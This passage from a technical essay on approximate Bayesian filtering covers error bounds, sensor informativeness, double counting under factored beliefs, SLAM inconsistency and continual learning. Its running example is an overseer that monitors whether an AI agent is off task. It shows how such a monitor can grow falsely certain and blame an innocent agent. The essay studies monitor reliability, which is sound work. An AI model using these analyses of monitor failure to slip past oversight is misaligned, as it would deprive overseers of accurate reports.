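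By Pinsker's inequality, two beliefs that are D nats apart can't differ by more than √(D/2) in the probability they give to any event. With an error of 0.0007 nats, no probability is off by more than 0.019, while the largest spike allows a difference of up to 0.18. The paper also reports the total absolute difference between the exact and stored probabilities for two variables of practical interest. This difference averaged 0.00013 and never exceeded 0.02 for a car's sideways action, and averaged 0.0019 and never exceeded 0.07 for its forward action.

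In a 3,000-step run on the water purification model, the error stayed below 0.06 nats except for one spike to 0.14. With overlapping groups, the largest error on the same evidence was 0.018.

These results are much better than the theorem guarantees. The paper also reports the guaranteed rate γ* for the three freeway groupings compared earlier. The errors for those groupings are averages over eight runs.

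| Grouping | Slowest group's mixing rate | r and q | Guaranteed rate γ* | Average error (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups that follow the structure | 0.00040 | 2 and 2 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0006 |
| Four smaller groups within those two | 0.00077 | 3 and 2 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.015 |
| Three groups that ignore the structure | 0.0022 | 3 and 3 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.13 |

At a contraction rate of 4 × 10⁻⁸, the bound on the total error is 25 million times the per-step error, so its numerical value is useless. Over 1,000 steps, the guaranteed contraction would remove only 0.004% of an error made at the start, so the theorem doesn't rule out errors simply adding up for the whole run.

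One of the paper's tests suggests that the system's own movement reduces errors faster than the guaranteed rate. When the overseer received no evidence, only this movement could reduce its errors, and the error still settled fairly soon at a constant level. Evidence reduced the average error further. The guaranteed rate assumes the worst pair of starting states in the slowest group and the largest number of links, but a typical step may be nowhere near that bad.

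The theory was more useful for ranking the groupings. The guaranteed rate is far lower for the three groups that ignore the structure, and these had by far the largest error. The rate is about the same for the other two groupings. Their total errors differ because splitting the two groups further discards more correlation, which increases the per-step error. But ranking by per-step error alone would have put the four small groups last, or level with the three. A designer therefore needs both quantities, and the theory doesn't give a precise way to trade one against the other. The two finer groupings also break one of the theorem's conditions, because some variables in different groups affect each other within a single time step.

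Both tests drew the evidence from the same model the overseer used. In two systems small enough to check, they show that repeated projection can be harmless when the model is right.

### The same principle in other systems

The argument doesn't depend on KL divergence or on a finite number of states. It assumes that the exact filter is stable, meaning that the beliefs of two exact overseers who start out differently but see the same evidence converge at a geometric rate. An approximate overseer makes a small error at each step. If each error is carried forward to the present by exact updating, the early ones have almost vanished and the recent ones are still small, so their sum is bounded.

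In *How to implement the Bayes' formula in the age of ML?*, Taghvaei and Mehta (2024) give a bound on the total error. If the distance between two beliefs after k exact updates is at most C · (1 − λ)^k times the initial distance, and each step adds an error of at most e, then the total error never exceeds C · e/λ. This bound has the same form as ε/γ, except for the constant C, which allows for filters in which the distance between beliefs grows for a while before it shrinks.

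*Ensemble Controlled-Flow Filtering for Implicit Data Assimilation* (Li, Zhao and Li, 2026) proves a version for total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two beliefs give to any event. Unlike KL divergence, total variation obeys the triangle inequality, so the error of one step can be the distance between the stored belief and the exact update of the previous stored belief. For an ADF overseer, these are the beliefs just after and just before projection, so the theorem doesn't need the implicit error.

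In exchange, it makes the stronger assumption that the whole update, including the conditioning step, is stable on the evidence that actually arrives, not only on average. Li and colleagues don't prove this for their own filter's applications, but they cite classical results that establish it when the system mixes uniformly and no reading is too much more likely in one state than in another. The changing alarm example meets both conditions, but many realistic systems meet neither. Even for a stable filter, the bound isn't very informative if disagreements fade slowly.

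Weiland and Hennig (2026) prove a bound specifically for ADF in *Scalable Bayesian Inference for Nonlinear Conservation Laws*. They simulate physical processes such as the spread of a tsunami, where one belief covers 28,566 quantities. After each time step, their method keeps every mean, approximately keeps every variance, and takes the correlations from a fixed pattern. The accumulated KL divergence is at most C₀/(1 − ρ) times the largest per-step error, where C₀ is a constant and ρ is the share of an old error that survives one step. This result also assumes the crucial step, which is that ρ is less than 1. Weiland and Hennig argue that this should hold whenever the evidence reveals every part of the state that doesn't settle down by itself, but they don't derive it.

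Their analysis also separates the per-step error into a part due to lost correlations, which shrinks with the square of the time step, and a part due to inexact variances, which doesn't shrink. They conclude that the total error approaches a fixed floor as the time steps get shorter. This conclusion treats ρ as constant, but earlier errors normally fade less during a shorter step. If ρ approaches 1 as the steps shrink, the bound given by the same formula could grow.

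Stability is easier to prove when the system is linear and its noise is Gaussian. Cheng, Sanz-Alonso and Waniorek (2026), in *Time-Uniform Accuracy of Ensemble Kalman Filters With Localization*, study a method that weather forecasters and other geoscientists use when even the covariance of a Gaussian belief is too large to store. The method represents the belief by a sample of possible states, often about a hundred for a state made up of a billion numbers. They prove that, with high probability, the sample's mean and covariance stay close to the exact ones at all times. The required sample size depends on how many directions of the state are uncertain at the start and how many are unstable, so it can be far smaller than the number of dimensions in the state.

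This guarantee holds only if the overseer knows the system's dynamics exactly, the dynamics contain no randomness, and the readings reveal every direction in which small differences grow. In the basic version of the filter, the only error comes from drawing the initial sample, so the theorem shows that this one early error stays bounded. The version closer to a factored belief divides the state into weakly linked blocks and updates each separately, which ignores correlations between blocks at every step. Cheng and colleagues prove that the resulting bias also stays within a bound proportional to the strength of the links. The required number of samples then grows only with the logarithm of the number of blocks. For this class of systems, the result supports Boyen and Koller's advice to divide a system where its parts interact weakly.

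The most general of the 2026 results doesn't require the system to forget anything. Del Moral and Gerber (2026), in *A perturbation theory for Feynman–Kac models and their particle interpretations*, show that if no step adds an error of more than Δ, the total error over any length of time is at most

C · Δ · ln(1 + 1/Δ)

The errors are again in total variation, and C depends on the system and the starting belief but not on the method of approximation. This bound is slightly weaker than one proportional to the per-step error Δ because of the logarithmic factor, which is 4.6 at Δ = 0.01 and 6.9 at Δ = 0.001. The result allows the state to range over an unlimited space and its movement to be unstable.

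The theorem places conditions on the evidence rather than on the system's movement. The evidence must keep the belief from spreading out, and the readings must be compatible with the model of how the state moves. If the state is a random walk, for example, the readings can drift without limit, but the jumps between successive readings must be bounded. Noise in a real sensor can occasionally produce a jump of any size. For readings that the model itself generates, the compatibility condition may therefore hold only over a finite period, so the bound for all time doesn't automatically apply.

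## Can informative evidence do the work of forgetting?

Boyen and Koller's bound relies on changes in the hidden state to shrink errors, so it is of little use when that state changes little or not at all. Evidence can also correct an error, because an overseer with a wrong belief makes wrong forecasts, and the readings that arrive then shift its belief toward the correct one. *Duality Theory for Filter Stability in Hidden Markov Models* (Mehta, 2026) divides research on forgetting a wrong starting belief into cases where the influence of the hidden state's past fades and cases where the evidence carries enough information about the state to correct the mistake.

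### What a single reading does

The mixing argument relied only on the fact that conditioning on a reading doesn't increase the error on average, but here the size of the average reduction also matters. This reduction equals the divergence between the exact posterior's forecast of the next reading and the stored belief's, so it is positive whenever the two forecasts differ.

Suppose an agent is either on task or off task and never switches between the two. An alarm sounds with probability 0.9 if the agent is off task and 0.1 if it is on task. The exact probability that the agent is off task is 0.01, but the overseer has stored 0.5. These numbers follow an example in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022).

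| Reading | How often it occurs | Exact probability off-task | Stored probability off-task | Error (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0.010 | 0.50 | 0.637 |
| Alarm | 10.8% | 0.083 | 0.90 | 1.833 |
| Silence | 89.2% | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.099 |
| Average after one reading | – | – | – | 0.286 |

An alarm nearly triples the error because it is weak evidence against an agent that is almost certainly on task, but it convinces an undecided overseer that the agent is off task. Getting no alarm is much more common and removes most of the error, so the average error falls by more than half. After three readings, the average error is 0.082 nats.

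If we replace the alarm with a status message that arrives 99% of the time whatever the agent is doing, both beliefs give the same forecast. Neither belief changes when a message arrives, so the error stays at 0.637 nats however many messages arrive.

### A bound that depends on the sensors

Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2007), in *The Value of Observation for Monitoring Dynamic Systems*, turned this into a bound on accumulated error. Their condition is that different beliefs must give different forecasts. Let ω be the largest number for which

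‖forecast from b₁ − forecast from b₂‖ ≥ ω · ‖b₁ − b₂‖

holds for every pair of beliefs, where the bars mean the total absolute difference. They call ω the value of observation. It is 1 if each reading identifies the state and 0 if some pair of different beliefs gives identical forecasts. A sensor that shows the true state with probability 1 − e, and otherwise a random state, has a value of 1 − e. The alarm above has a value of 0.8.

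The condition doesn't restrict how the system moves. Even-Dar and colleagues consider this its main advantage over mixing, since an overseer can often add or improve sensors but usually can't change the system's dynamics.

Their overseer conditions on the reading and applies the transition formula as usual. It then mixes a small share u of the uniform distribution into the result:

new belief = (1 − u) · updated belief + u · uniform belief

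With N states, every state keeps a probability of at least u/N. Without this floor, the overseer could give the true state so little probability that new evidence would take a very long time to raise it again. The mixing adds at most u · ln N nats of error at each step.

The overseer's formulas may also be slightly wrong. For each state, let the transition formula be within ε_T nats of the truth and the formula for readings within ε_O nats. The expected accumulated error Eₜ then satisfies

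Eₜ₊₁ ≤ Eₜ + ε − α · Eₜ²

with ε = ε_T + u · ln N + 3ω√ε_O and α = ω² / (2 · ln²(N/u)). The errors that enter at each step make up ε, and the last term is what the evidence removes. It contains a square because two forecasts that differ by a small amount have a divergence of roughly that amount squared.

An overseer that starts close enough to the exact posterior never exceeds the level at which the two effects balance:

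√(ε/α) = (ln(N/u)/ω) · √(2ε)

If the overseer starts anywhere else, its expected error eventually comes arbitrarily close to this level. The bound doesn't grow with time, but it shrinks more slowly with ε than the mixing bound does. Mixing removes a fixed share of the error, which makes its limit proportional to ε. Evidence removes a smaller share as the error shrinks, so the limit here is proportional to √ε if we ignore the logarithm, and cutting ε by a factor of 100 reduces it only by a factor of 10.

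For the two-state alarm, if ε_T = 0.001 and u is chosen so that the mixing adds another 0.001, the bound is 0.57 nats when the sensor model is exact. If the sensor model is also off by ε_O = 0.001 nats, the bound rises to about 3.6 nats, because it depends on the fourth root of ε_O. Halving the part of the bound that comes from ε_O requires a sensor model sixteen times as accurate. These bounds are too large to certify a monitor, but Boyen and Koller's theorem doesn't allow for any modelling error.

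Even-Dar and colleagues state that a similar theorem covers an overseer that also projects onto factored beliefs, provided the implicit error of each projection (the error it adds relative to the exact posterior) is limited. They omit the proof for lack of space, and one step needs care because projection can push a state's probability below the floor, and mixing in the uniform distribution afterwards generally produces a belief that is no longer factored. An overseer could instead apply a floor to each fact separately, but the floor for the joint states would then be much lower.

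### Why the square root shrinks faster

If ε is zero, the 2007 recursion guarantees only that the error falls roughly like 1/t, whereas mixing makes it fall geometrically. Golowich and colleagues show that the slower rate comes from how the earlier proof measures progress. They study partially observable decision processes, in which someone also acts on the system, and call the same condition observability.

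Suppose the agent is certainly on task, but the overseer assigns a probability of 0.01 to its being off task. The error is 0.01005 nats. Silence makes the error about nine times smaller, and an alarm makes it almost nine times larger. Silence is nine times as common, but the rare increase is so large that it nearly offsets the frequent decrease, and the average error is still 0.0097 nats, a fall of 3.4%. If the overseer starts at 0.0001 instead, the fall is less than 0.04%, so no fixed percentage reduction holds for every pair of beliefs.

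Taking the square root of the error gives less weight to rare, large values. In the same example, silence divides the square root by about three and an alarm multiplies it by about three, so its average falls by 40%, from 0.100 to 0.060. The average also falls by about 40% if the overseer starts at 0.0001.

Golowich and colleagues prove that something similar happens in every observable system. One reading multiplies the expected square root of the error by at most

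1 − ω² / (2¹⁴ · max(1, D))

where D is the KL divergence before the reading. The proof has two cases. If the error after the reading varies a lot from one reading to another, averaging square roots gives a lower figure than taking the root of the average. If it varies little, the two beliefs must be far enough apart in absolute terms for their forecasts to differ substantially. The transition step can't increase the divergence, so the argument carries over to the full update.

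The guaranteed rate weakens when D is above 1, so the paper gives a second proof using the Rényi divergence D₂(p‖q) = ln Σₛ p(s)²/q(s), which is more sensitive to states where q is too low. Each reading multiplies the expected value of √(exp(D₂/4) − 1) by at most 1 − ω⁴/2⁴⁰, however far apart the beliefs are. An overseer that deletes its whole history and restarts from a uniform belief therefore gets close to the exact posterior again, and the number of readings this takes grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the accuracy required.

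The first lemma also has a consequence for projection. Suppose no projection adds more than ε of implicit error and a floor keeps the total error below M nats, where M is at least 1. Since √(a + b) is at most √a + √b, each projection adds at most √ε to the square root, and the expected square root of the error never settles above

2¹⁴ · M · √ε / ω²

Squaring this gives a typical error proportional to ε, as with mixing, apart from the effect of M. But the constants are very large. For the alarm, the lemma guarantees a reduction of only 0.004% per reading, compared with 40% in the example.

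Part of the slowness is unavoidable when sensors are weak. For a static two-state system whose sensor is right with probability ½ + g, Golowich and colleagues prove that the expected error after t readings can't fall faster than exp(−16g²t), up to a constant. With a sensor that is right 51% of the time, cutting the error tenfold takes at least about 1,400 readings.

### Readings that nearly reveal the state

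For very good sensors, a guarantee with a factor of 1 − ω⁴/2⁴⁰ is absurdly pessimistic, since even a perfect sensor gets almost no credit. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, prove a sharper result. They assume that each reading identifies the state with probability 1 − δ and follows an arbitrary distribution otherwise. If an overseer restarts from a uniform belief over N states, then after L readings its expected total absolute difference from the exact posterior is at most

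2√N · (8δ)^(L/2)

Each reading multiplies the guaranteed bound on the difference by √(8δ), so the bound shrinks only if δ is below 1/8. With 100 states and δ = 0.01, the difference is at most 0.036 after five readings, out of a maximum of 2. The guarantee holds whether the state is static or moves at random.

Even the square root of the KL divergence is too coarse for this proof. Suppose δ = 0.01 and the stored belief gives the true state a probability of only 0.0001. A correct reading raises that probability about a hundredfold, to 0.0098, but the total variation distance falls only from 0.9999 to 0.990, and the KL divergence only halves, from 9.2 to 4.6 nats. Song and colleagues therefore multiply the total variation distance by the largest ratio π(s)/q(s). That product falls from about 10,000 to 101, and its square root shrinks by a factor of √(8δ) on average.

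For the alarm, δ is 0.1 and the guaranteed factor is 0.89, which is the same order of magnitude as the 0.6 in the example. Tests on simulated walking robots gave weaker support. Song and colleagues trained belief models on the last two to five observations and compared them with a model that used ten. The divergence fell only modestly as the number of observations rose, and it didn't predict how well controllers performed across tasks. The models were learned approximations, so the tests don't check the theorem directly.

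### What the evidence has to distinguish

All these guarantees require the readings to separate every pair of beliefs. This is demanding because there must be at least as many possible readings as states. The original alarm example has four states but only two readings, and the alarm is equally likely when only the agent is at fault and when only the log is, so its value of observation is zero.

Even when each fact has its own sensor, the value of observation can be very small for all the facts together. If thirty yes-or-no facts each have a sensor that is right 90% of the time, the value of observation is 0.8 for each fact but 0.8³⁰, or about 0.001, for all thirty. The joint mixing rate fell in much the same way. Even-Dar and colleagues left open whether an overseer could still keep track if the readings were uninformative in only a few states.

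Weaker conditions are enough if the speed of forgetting doesn't matter. Mehta calls a system observable if any two different starting beliefs eventually give different forecasts for whole sequences of readings, even when no single reading separates them. A system is detectable if every difference that the readings can't reveal dies out through the system's own movement. In a detectable system, evidence can therefore correct some errors while the system's movement removes the rest. When the system is finite and every reading is possible in every state, an overseer eventually forgets a wrong starting belief if and only if the system is detectable, a result that Golowich and colleagues credit to van Handel. For systems with continuous states, *Large-time behavior and accuracy of the Mean-Field Ensemble Kalman Filter* (2026) notes that such a guarantee is known only in the linear Gaussian case.

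Unless every reading is possible in every state, even a perfect sensor can fail to correct a wrong belief. Mehta describes a system, due to Kaijser, with four positions in a ring. At each step the system stays put or moves one place on, with equal probability, and a perfect sensor reports whether its position is odd or even. The overseer always knows whether the system has moved, but never learns which of two opposite positions it started from. A wrong belief about the start therefore persists forever, even though the system visits all four positions. A little sensor noise prevents this, because the overseer loses count of the moves and its initial belief about the start gradually stops affecting its belief about the current position.

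The averages also depend on how often each reading really occurs. In the first table, alarms arrive 10.8% of the time, as the exact posterior implies, but the stored belief implies 50%. If alarms arrived that often, the average error after one reading would be 0.97 nats, higher than the 0.637 before it. An overseer that used its own forecasts to estimate how much a sensor will help would therefore weight the readings wrongly. If its formula for the readings is badly wrong, the true process may produce misleading readings often enough that conditioning increases the error on average.

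## When does the error keep growing?

In the original alarm example, the mixing rate and the value of observation are both zero, so neither change nor evidence is guaranteed to shrink an error. If the alarm keeps sounding, an ADF overseer grows steadily more certain that the agent is off-task, although the evidence never supports a probability above 50%.

### Double counting

Let a be the stored probability that the agent is off-task (A). A and B started with the same probability and the alarm treats them alike, so a is also the stored probability that the log is faulty (B). The factored belief gives (1 − a)² to neither being true, which puts the chance of an alarm at 0.9 − 0.8(1 − a)². If A is true, that chance is 0.9. Projection keeps the probability of each fact, so after one more alarm the stored probability is

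a′ = 0.9a / (0.9 − 0.8(1 − a)²)

The exact probability of A after n alarms is 0.1 / (0.19 + 0.81/9ⁿ), which never exceeds 0.1/0.19, or 0.526.

| Alarms in a row | Exact probability of A | Stored probability of A | Explicit error of the latest projection (nats) | Accumulated error (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.357 | 0.357 | 0.090 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.565 | 0.121 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.523 | 0.679 | 0.074 | 0.60 |
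| 4 | 0.526 | 0.747 | 0.046 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.526 | 0.792 | 0.031 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.526 | 0.891 | 0.008 | 1.36 |
| 100 | 0.526 | 0.989 | 0.00008 | 3.40 |

After a few alarms, the exact posterior has nearly ruled out the state in which nothing is wrong. It gives most of the probability to a problem with either the agent or the log, and little to both, but further alarms don't help tell which. The factored belief can't represent "one or the other". After the fifth alarm, the overseer's updated belief gives a probability of 0.008 to nothing being wrong, and the projection raises that to 0.043. The sixth alarm cuts it to 0.005, and the projection raises it again to 0.031. Each new alarm therefore moves probability to A and B from a state that earlier alarms had already nearly ruled out, and the same ambiguous evidence ends up counting in full for both explanations. After ten alarms, the stored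 belief gives a probability of 0.79 to both being true, while the exact posterior gives 0.05.

In the recursion, each alarm raises 1/(1 − a) by an amount that approaches 8/9, so after n alarms the overseer's remaining doubt about A is roughly 9/(8n). The accumulated error grows with the logarithm of n, by about 2.2 nats for every tenfold increase in alarms. In the version where facts could start afresh, the same run of alarms left the error at 0.365 nats.

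The overseer's explicit errors fall roughly as 1/n² and add up to only about half a nat, even over an endless run of alarms. Its implicit errors, which it can't compute, fall only as 1/n, so their sum grows without limit. Small and shrinking explicit errors are therefore no evidence that the total error will stay small.

A hundred alarms in a row is a very unlikely sequence, but the result doesn't depend on it. Suppose that something is wrong and the alarm sounds in its usual 90% of readings. If q is the chance of an alarm according to the stored belief, the average ratio of the new stored probability to the old one is

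0.9²/q + 0.1²/(1 − q)

This equals 1 when q is 0.9 and is larger for any other q. The stored probability of A therefore rises on average with every reading. Since it can't go above 1, it must converge, and the only value it can converge to is 1. The climb is slower than in an unbroken run, but it happens with certainty even when only the log is at fault. The overseer then becomes sure that an innocent agent is off-task, while the exact probability tends to 0.526. The exact and stored beliefs agree in the long run only when nothing is wrong, because most readings are then silent and both probabilities go to zero.

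### The order of the evidence

For a static hidden state, Bayes' rule multiplies the starting belief by one factor for each piece of evidence, and the final belief is the same in any order. ADF projects between the multiplications, so its final belief can depend heavily on the order.

| Evidence, in order | Exact probability of A | Stored probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm, silence | 0.100 | 0.083 |
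| Silence, alarm | 0.100 | 0.099 |
| Nine alarms, silence | 0.526 | 0.788 |
| Silence, nine alarms | 0.526 | 0.865 |
| Five alarms, then the log proves faulty | 0.100 | 0.792 |
| The log proves faulty, then five alarms | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The last two rows contain the same six pieces of evidence in a different order. If the overseer checks the log first, it knows that the fault explains every alarm, so its probability for A stays where it began. An overseer that checks the log after the alarms has already raised its probability for A, and it no longer has the correlation that would let it lower that probability when it finds the fault. Further alarms won't help, because with a faulty log they are equally likely whatever the agent is doing, so only evidence about the agent itself can bring the probability down.

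If the log instead proves sound after five alarms, the exact probability of A jumps to 0.9998 and the stored one again stays at 0.792. An overseer that can choose the order should therefore collect evidence that separates the explanations before evidence that doesn't. An overseer that had kept its old evidence could go back over it after the check, but ADF discards it.

### When the evidence settles the answer

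Static problems don't always end like this. In *A Bayesian approach to on-line learning*, Opper and Winther showed that the same two-step loop with a Gaussian belief family is asymptotically efficient, meaning that as evidence accumulates, the overseer's estimate becomes as accurate as the best estimate anyone could make from the whole record.

The case of a single unknown θ shows roughly why. Let J be the Fisher information, the average precision that one reading adds to the belief. After n readings the stored variance is about 1/(nJ). Each reading moves the stored mean by that variance times the slope of the reading's log-likelihood. At the true θ the slope is a random number s with average zero and variance J, and at a mean that is off by e it is about s − J·e. The error in the mean therefore follows

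eₙ ≈ (1 − 1/n) · eₙ₋₁ + sₙ/(nJ)

Multiplying by n gives n·eₙ ≈ (n − 1)·eₙ₋₁ + sₙ/J, so n·eₙ is a running sum of independent terms, each with variance 1/J. The variance of eₙ is then 1/(nJ), which is the theoretical optimum and matches the variance the overseer has stored. A mistake left over from the early readings shrinks as 1/n, while the width of the belief shrinks only as 1/√n, so new evidence eventually outweighs the mistake even though the overseer forgets nothing.

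Each projection also introduces less error as n grows. Over a range as narrow as 1/√n, the logarithm of a smooth likelihood is almost a parabola, and multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a parabola gives another Gaussian. The leading departure from a parabola is a cubic term of size n^(−3/2). The divergence introduced by one projection scales as the square of that term, so it falls as 1/n³. The divergence per projection fell quickly in the alarm example too, but that didn't help because after the first few alarms, the next one carried almost no new information. Here, each reading carries new information about θ.

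The recursive variational Gaussian approximation (R-VGA) is a current method of this kind. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) describes its update, which replaces the belief after each observation with the Gaussian that minimizes D(q‖p). ADF uses the opposite direction, but the choice of direction matters less as the belief approaches a Gaussian. The update needs the average slope and curvature of the log-likelihood under the new Gaussian, so the new Gaussian appears on both sides of the equation and the overseer has to solve for it. In linear regression with Gaussian noise, R-VGA reduces to the Kalman filter and adds no approximation error.

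These results depend on several conditions. The number of unknowns must stay fixed as the evidence grows, and the readings must be independent given the unknowns. The likelihood must be smooth, the true values must be among those the overseer considers, and the stored belief must be near the right answer rather than near another peak. The readings must also carry information about every combination of the unknowns, a condition the alarm does not meet.

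The Gaussian must also keep its correlations, because dropping them can cause errors even when the evidence identifies the answer. Suppose an overseer is learning the weights of two signals in a linear forecast. The signals have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and the noise has variance 1. After n readings, the exact variance of each weight is about 5.3/n. If the overseer uses ADF to project onto factored Gaussians, each projection preserves the variance of each weight exactly, because of the direction of the divergence that ADF minimises. But over many projections the variances still shrink too fast, and after n readings the stored variance is only about 1/n. This is 19% of the correct value, the same shrinkage that minimising D(q‖p) produced in one step.

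Factoring also makes the estimates less accurate. The readings constrain the sum of the two weights much more than their difference, and the factored overseer takes steps that are too small to correct the difference. The initial error in the difference shrinks only as n^(−0.1), so halving it takes about a thousand times as many readings. If each weight starts with a variance of 1, roughly half of that error remains after a thousand readings, while the stored standard deviation of each weight has fallen to 0.03. The overseer's error therefore grows relative to the uncertainty it reports as it sees more data.

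Storing every correlation takes a number of entries that grows with the square of the number of unknowns, which is often too many. *The limited-memory recursive variational Gaussian approximation (L-RVGA)* (2023) presents a version of R-VGA whose storage grows only linearly. Dropping correlations this way is safe only if they won't be needed to process later evidence.

Single-pass methods can do well even when the textbook conditions don't hold. Tank and colleagues found that one pass of their ADF method over a modest-sized collection of documents performed nearly as well as a sampling algorithm that went through the collection hundreds of times. The clusters are static, but each document usually provides strong evidence of which cluster it belongs to.

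### A heading that no measurement reveals

The clearest case of growing error in a system engineers use comes from robotics. A robot in an unfamiliar place has to map its surroundings while working out its own position on the map, a problem called simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM). The classic solution stores a single Gaussian over the robot's position, its heading and the position of every beacon, including the correlations between them. The exact belief isn't Gaussian, because the sensor readings depend nonlinearly on these quantities. The extended Kalman filter replaces each nonlinear formula with a linear approximation at the current estimate, then updates as if the approximation were exact. This is cruder than projecting onto the nearest Gaussian, but it also simplifies the belief at every update.

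Engineers already knew that they couldn't drop the correlations, because early systems that treated the robot and the beacons as independent had become overconfident and spoiled the maps. In 2001, Julier and Uhlmann's *A Counter Example to the Theory of Simultaneous Localization and Map Building* proved that the method was unsound even with the full covariance, though most people in the field had believed otherwise.

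In Julier and Uhlmann's simplest case, a vehicle stands still and repeatedly measures the distance and bearing of one beacon. If the vehicle actually faces a few degrees to the left of its estimated heading, the beacon's true position is rotated around the vehicle by the same angle, and every reading is the same. The readings therefore contain no information about the heading, and the stored uncertainty about it should never change. Julier and Uhlmann showed that it stays unchanged exactly when the straight-line formulas the filter used to place the beacon on the map cancel against those it uses for each later reading. They always cancel for the vehicle's position, but for its heading they cancel only if the estimated direction of the beacon is the same as at the first sighting, and noise in the readings constantly shifts that estimate.

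Their formulas give the size of the effect. If the two directions differ by an angle Δ and the beacon is at distance r, the filter calculates that a heading error of δ radians would change the measured distance by r · sin(Δ) · δ, when the true change is zero. In their simulation, the beacon was about 120 meters away and the starting uncertainty in the heading was 5 degrees. If Δ were one degree, the filter would calculate that a 5-degree heading error changes the distance by 18 centimeters. The sensor's own error was 50 centimeters, so the filter treats each reading as only weak evidence about the heading, but this evidence accumulates over many readings.

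By the end of the run, the stored variance of the heading had dropped below 6% of its initial value. The reported uncertainty had fallen from 5 degrees to about 1.2, although the vehicle had gained no new information. This made the beacon's estimated position wrong. In another run, the vehicle jumped by a precisely known amount at the tenth step, and the false gain in confidence was dramatic. Increasing the sensor noise assumed in the filter doesn't solve the problem, because the condition depends on the structure of the formulas. If the heading estimate changes for one level of sensor noise, it changes for all of them.

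Julier and Uhlmann then simulated a vehicle driving in a circle among five beacons, with random disturbances to its speed and steering. For the first 3,000 steps, the errors stayed within the two-standard-deviation limits that the filter reported. Before step 5,000, or about 1,000 updates per beacon, the map had become inconsistent, with errors larger than the stored uncertainty allowed. The vehicle's random movement did not prevent this, because the beacons don't move and rotating the vehicle and the map together changes none of the readings. The evidence for the moving vehicle comes from simulation rather than proof, but it suggests that short trials can miss this kind of fault in a monitor. Julier and Uhlmann suspected that the fault had gone unnoticed because most published runs lasted only a few hundred steps, and the few long ones used a compass, which filters out most of the error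 by measuring the heading directly.

Discarding old states can create the same false information. *An Observability-Constrained Sliding Window Filter for SLAM* (Huang, Mourikis and Roumeliotis, 2011) examines filters that keep a window of recent states and fold everything older into a summary. Such a filter can redo its straight-line approximations for the measurements it still holds, but the summary stays fixed. The paper compares this filter with an estimator that keeps the full record, counting the independent directions in which the readings provide no information. The windowed filter has fewer of these directions, so it gains false information in at least one direction where the full record provides none.

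A common fix is to treat static things as if they changed over time. Julier and Uhlmann left open whether anyone could build a consistent map without adding such artificial noise to the beacons. In the alarm example, an overseer could assume that each fact has a 0.3 chance of resetting before every reading, though neither ever does. After a long run of alarms, it would store a probability of 0.625 for A instead of approaching 1, and its error relative to the correct static posterior would level off at 0.56 nats. But it would forget good evidence just as fast. If it found that the log was faulty, it would start to doubt that finding at the next reading and would soon blame the agent again.

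A better-chosen approximation can avoid this trade. In *An EKF-SLAM algorithm with consistency properties*, Barrau and Bonnabel (2015) proved that a variant called the invariant extended Kalman filter cures this type of inconsistency for two-dimensional maps of point landmarks, and they illustrated the result with simulations. The variant measures error in coordinates that match the symmetry of the problem. In these coordinates, rotating the whole map is the same direction at every estimate, so the straight-line formulas keep cancelling. The overseer still stores a single Gaussian, but it needs to know in advance which facts it can't learn from the evidence.

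### Passing a belief from task to task

Machine learning researchers have tried repeated projection on a much larger static unknown, the weights of a neural network. A network that learns several tasks in turn tends to overwrite what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. One possible remedy, based on Bayes' rule, is to keep a belief about the weights and use the posterior from one task as the prior for the next. Exact updating would give the same belief as training on all the tasks together. Variational continual learning, an early method, approximates each posterior with a factored Gaussian.

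Kessler, Cobb and colleagues (2023), in *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning*, found that the variational method mostly failed to prevent forgetting. They split a standard set of handwritten digits into five tasks with two digits each. When all five tasks shared a single set of outputs, the network forgot earlier tasks almost as much as it did under ordinary training with no protection. The method did better with separate outputs for each task, but then much of what the network retains is stored in those outputs rather than in the belief that the method passes on.

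Kessler and colleagues tested whether the factored Gaussian was causing the forgetting by replacing it with a much richer approximation. They drew samples from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that they describe as the gold standard, fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the samples, and used the mixture as the prior for the next task. The network had only ten hidden units, and each of the five tasks was to separate circles from squares on a plane. When the sampler had the data from all five tasks at once, the network classified every test point correctly, so a belief that solved all of them existed. But the network still forgot earlier tasks when they came one at a time, and the richer belief did not noticeably improve on the factored one.

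Kessler and colleagues checked that the sampler had converged and that the fitted mixture did as well as the original samples on the current task. They traced the failure to the fit, which had removed probability from regions of weight space that the next task needed. The projected belief had a similar flaw after the first alarm. It gave the right probability for each fact but had lost the correlation needed for a later log check. A test on the evidence seen so far can't detect the loss of information that matters only for later evidence. Kessler and colleagues also worked through a simple linear example with exact updating. The model allowed only one average for two different tasks, so it ended up tracking the average of both, a kind of forgetting that even perfect projection can't prevent.

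Despite this result, *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (2025), a survey, presents updating a prior from task to task as a principled basis for the field. Part of the later progress has come from making the unknown parameters easier to summarise. In *On Sequential Maximum a Posteriori Inference for Continual Learning*, Zhu and Kuruoğlu (2024) freeze a network that has already learned to extract image features and train only a classifier on top. They then summarise the loss on all past tasks with an accurate quadratic function that includes every cross term, which amounts to a Gaussian belief that keeps all the correlations. On many of their sequences of image tasks, this performed about as well as training on all the tasks together.

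Freezing the features probably helps because a small classifier has fewer unknowns and fewer rival peaks than a whole network, and the evidence bears on most of those unknowns. This brings it much closer to the conditions under which Gaussian updating works. Zhu and Kuruoğlu also tried a small neural network as the summary of past losses, which did well on simple data with few inputs. Neither method scales to large networks.

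## Does going back over old evidence repair the damage?

In the static alarm example, ten alarms in a row are identical pieces of evidence, but ADF gives them very different weights. With a factored belief, the first alarm multiplies the odds that the agent is off-task (A) by 5, the second by 2.3 and the tenth by only 1.12. Each multiplier depends on how likely the overseer thought a faulty log (B) was when that alarm sounded. Expectation propagation (EP), which Minka developed from ADF, lets the overseer go back and revise each multiplier using all the other evidence.

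### Revising one piece of evidence at a time

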